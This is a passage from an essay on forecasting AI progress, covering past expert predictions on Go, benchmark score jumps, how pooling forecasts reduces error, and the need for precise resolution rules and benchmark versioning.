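The history of Go suggests that experts notice when a goal gets closer, even if they misjudge how long it will take to reach. Hut suggested a hundred years when the actual wait was nineteen, and Coulom suggested ten when it was less than two. Both estimates were about five times too long, but they fell as the actual wait got shorter. Yudkowsky's prediction that the signs would be disputed has held up better. In the October 2026 poll, AI researchers disagreed even about whether human-level AI already existed.

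### Better forecasting practice

Forecasters should use wider ranges when they have few past results. A commenter on *AI Forecasting One Year In* suggested checking how far scores on earlier benchmarks had moved soon after release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, much like the jump on the MATH benchmark. The range also has to include measurement error. Cotra forecast 24 hours, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours, but METR's 95% range for a model it had already tested was 5.3 to 66 hours.

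A measured trend is a good starting point. A forecaster who departs from it should have a better reason than the test looking hard, which was the only reason some respondents gave for doing so on Cybench. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale, reports that a trend forecast made in September 2024 would have been only slightly too low. The choice of curve can still cause large errors. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), an S-shaped curve closely matched a model's test accuracy over its first 80,000 training steps, but its forecast for step 1.4 million was far too high. It is safer to calculate several trends and show how much they differ.

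Pooling forecasts usually helps. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* covers 152 settled questions and finds that the combined forecasts clearly beat simple baselines, although Open Philanthropy notes that they were less accurate than the site's forecasts on other subjects. If each forecaster's error is the sum of a shared part with variance *s*² and an individual part with variance *v*², the average of *n* forecasts has an error variance of

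*s*² + *v*²/*n*.

Adding people reduces only the second term. Sixty forecasters who all fail to foresee the same new method will still be wrong together.

Questions also need precise rules before the results come in. Cotra predicted that in 2026 AI would probably not write a paper from scratch that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that the agents could not explain the work well enough to write the paper. She decided AI had beaten the prediction "in spirit". A rule about how much a person may edit the text would have made the verdict clearer.

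For forecasts based on benchmarks, Costa recommends stating the version of the test, the tools and computing budget the AI may use, and the method for converting scores if the test changes. Organizers would also have to run enough systems on both versions of the test. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference in scale between them would take about 23 to 31 systems, but the comparisons in the audit had only six or seven.
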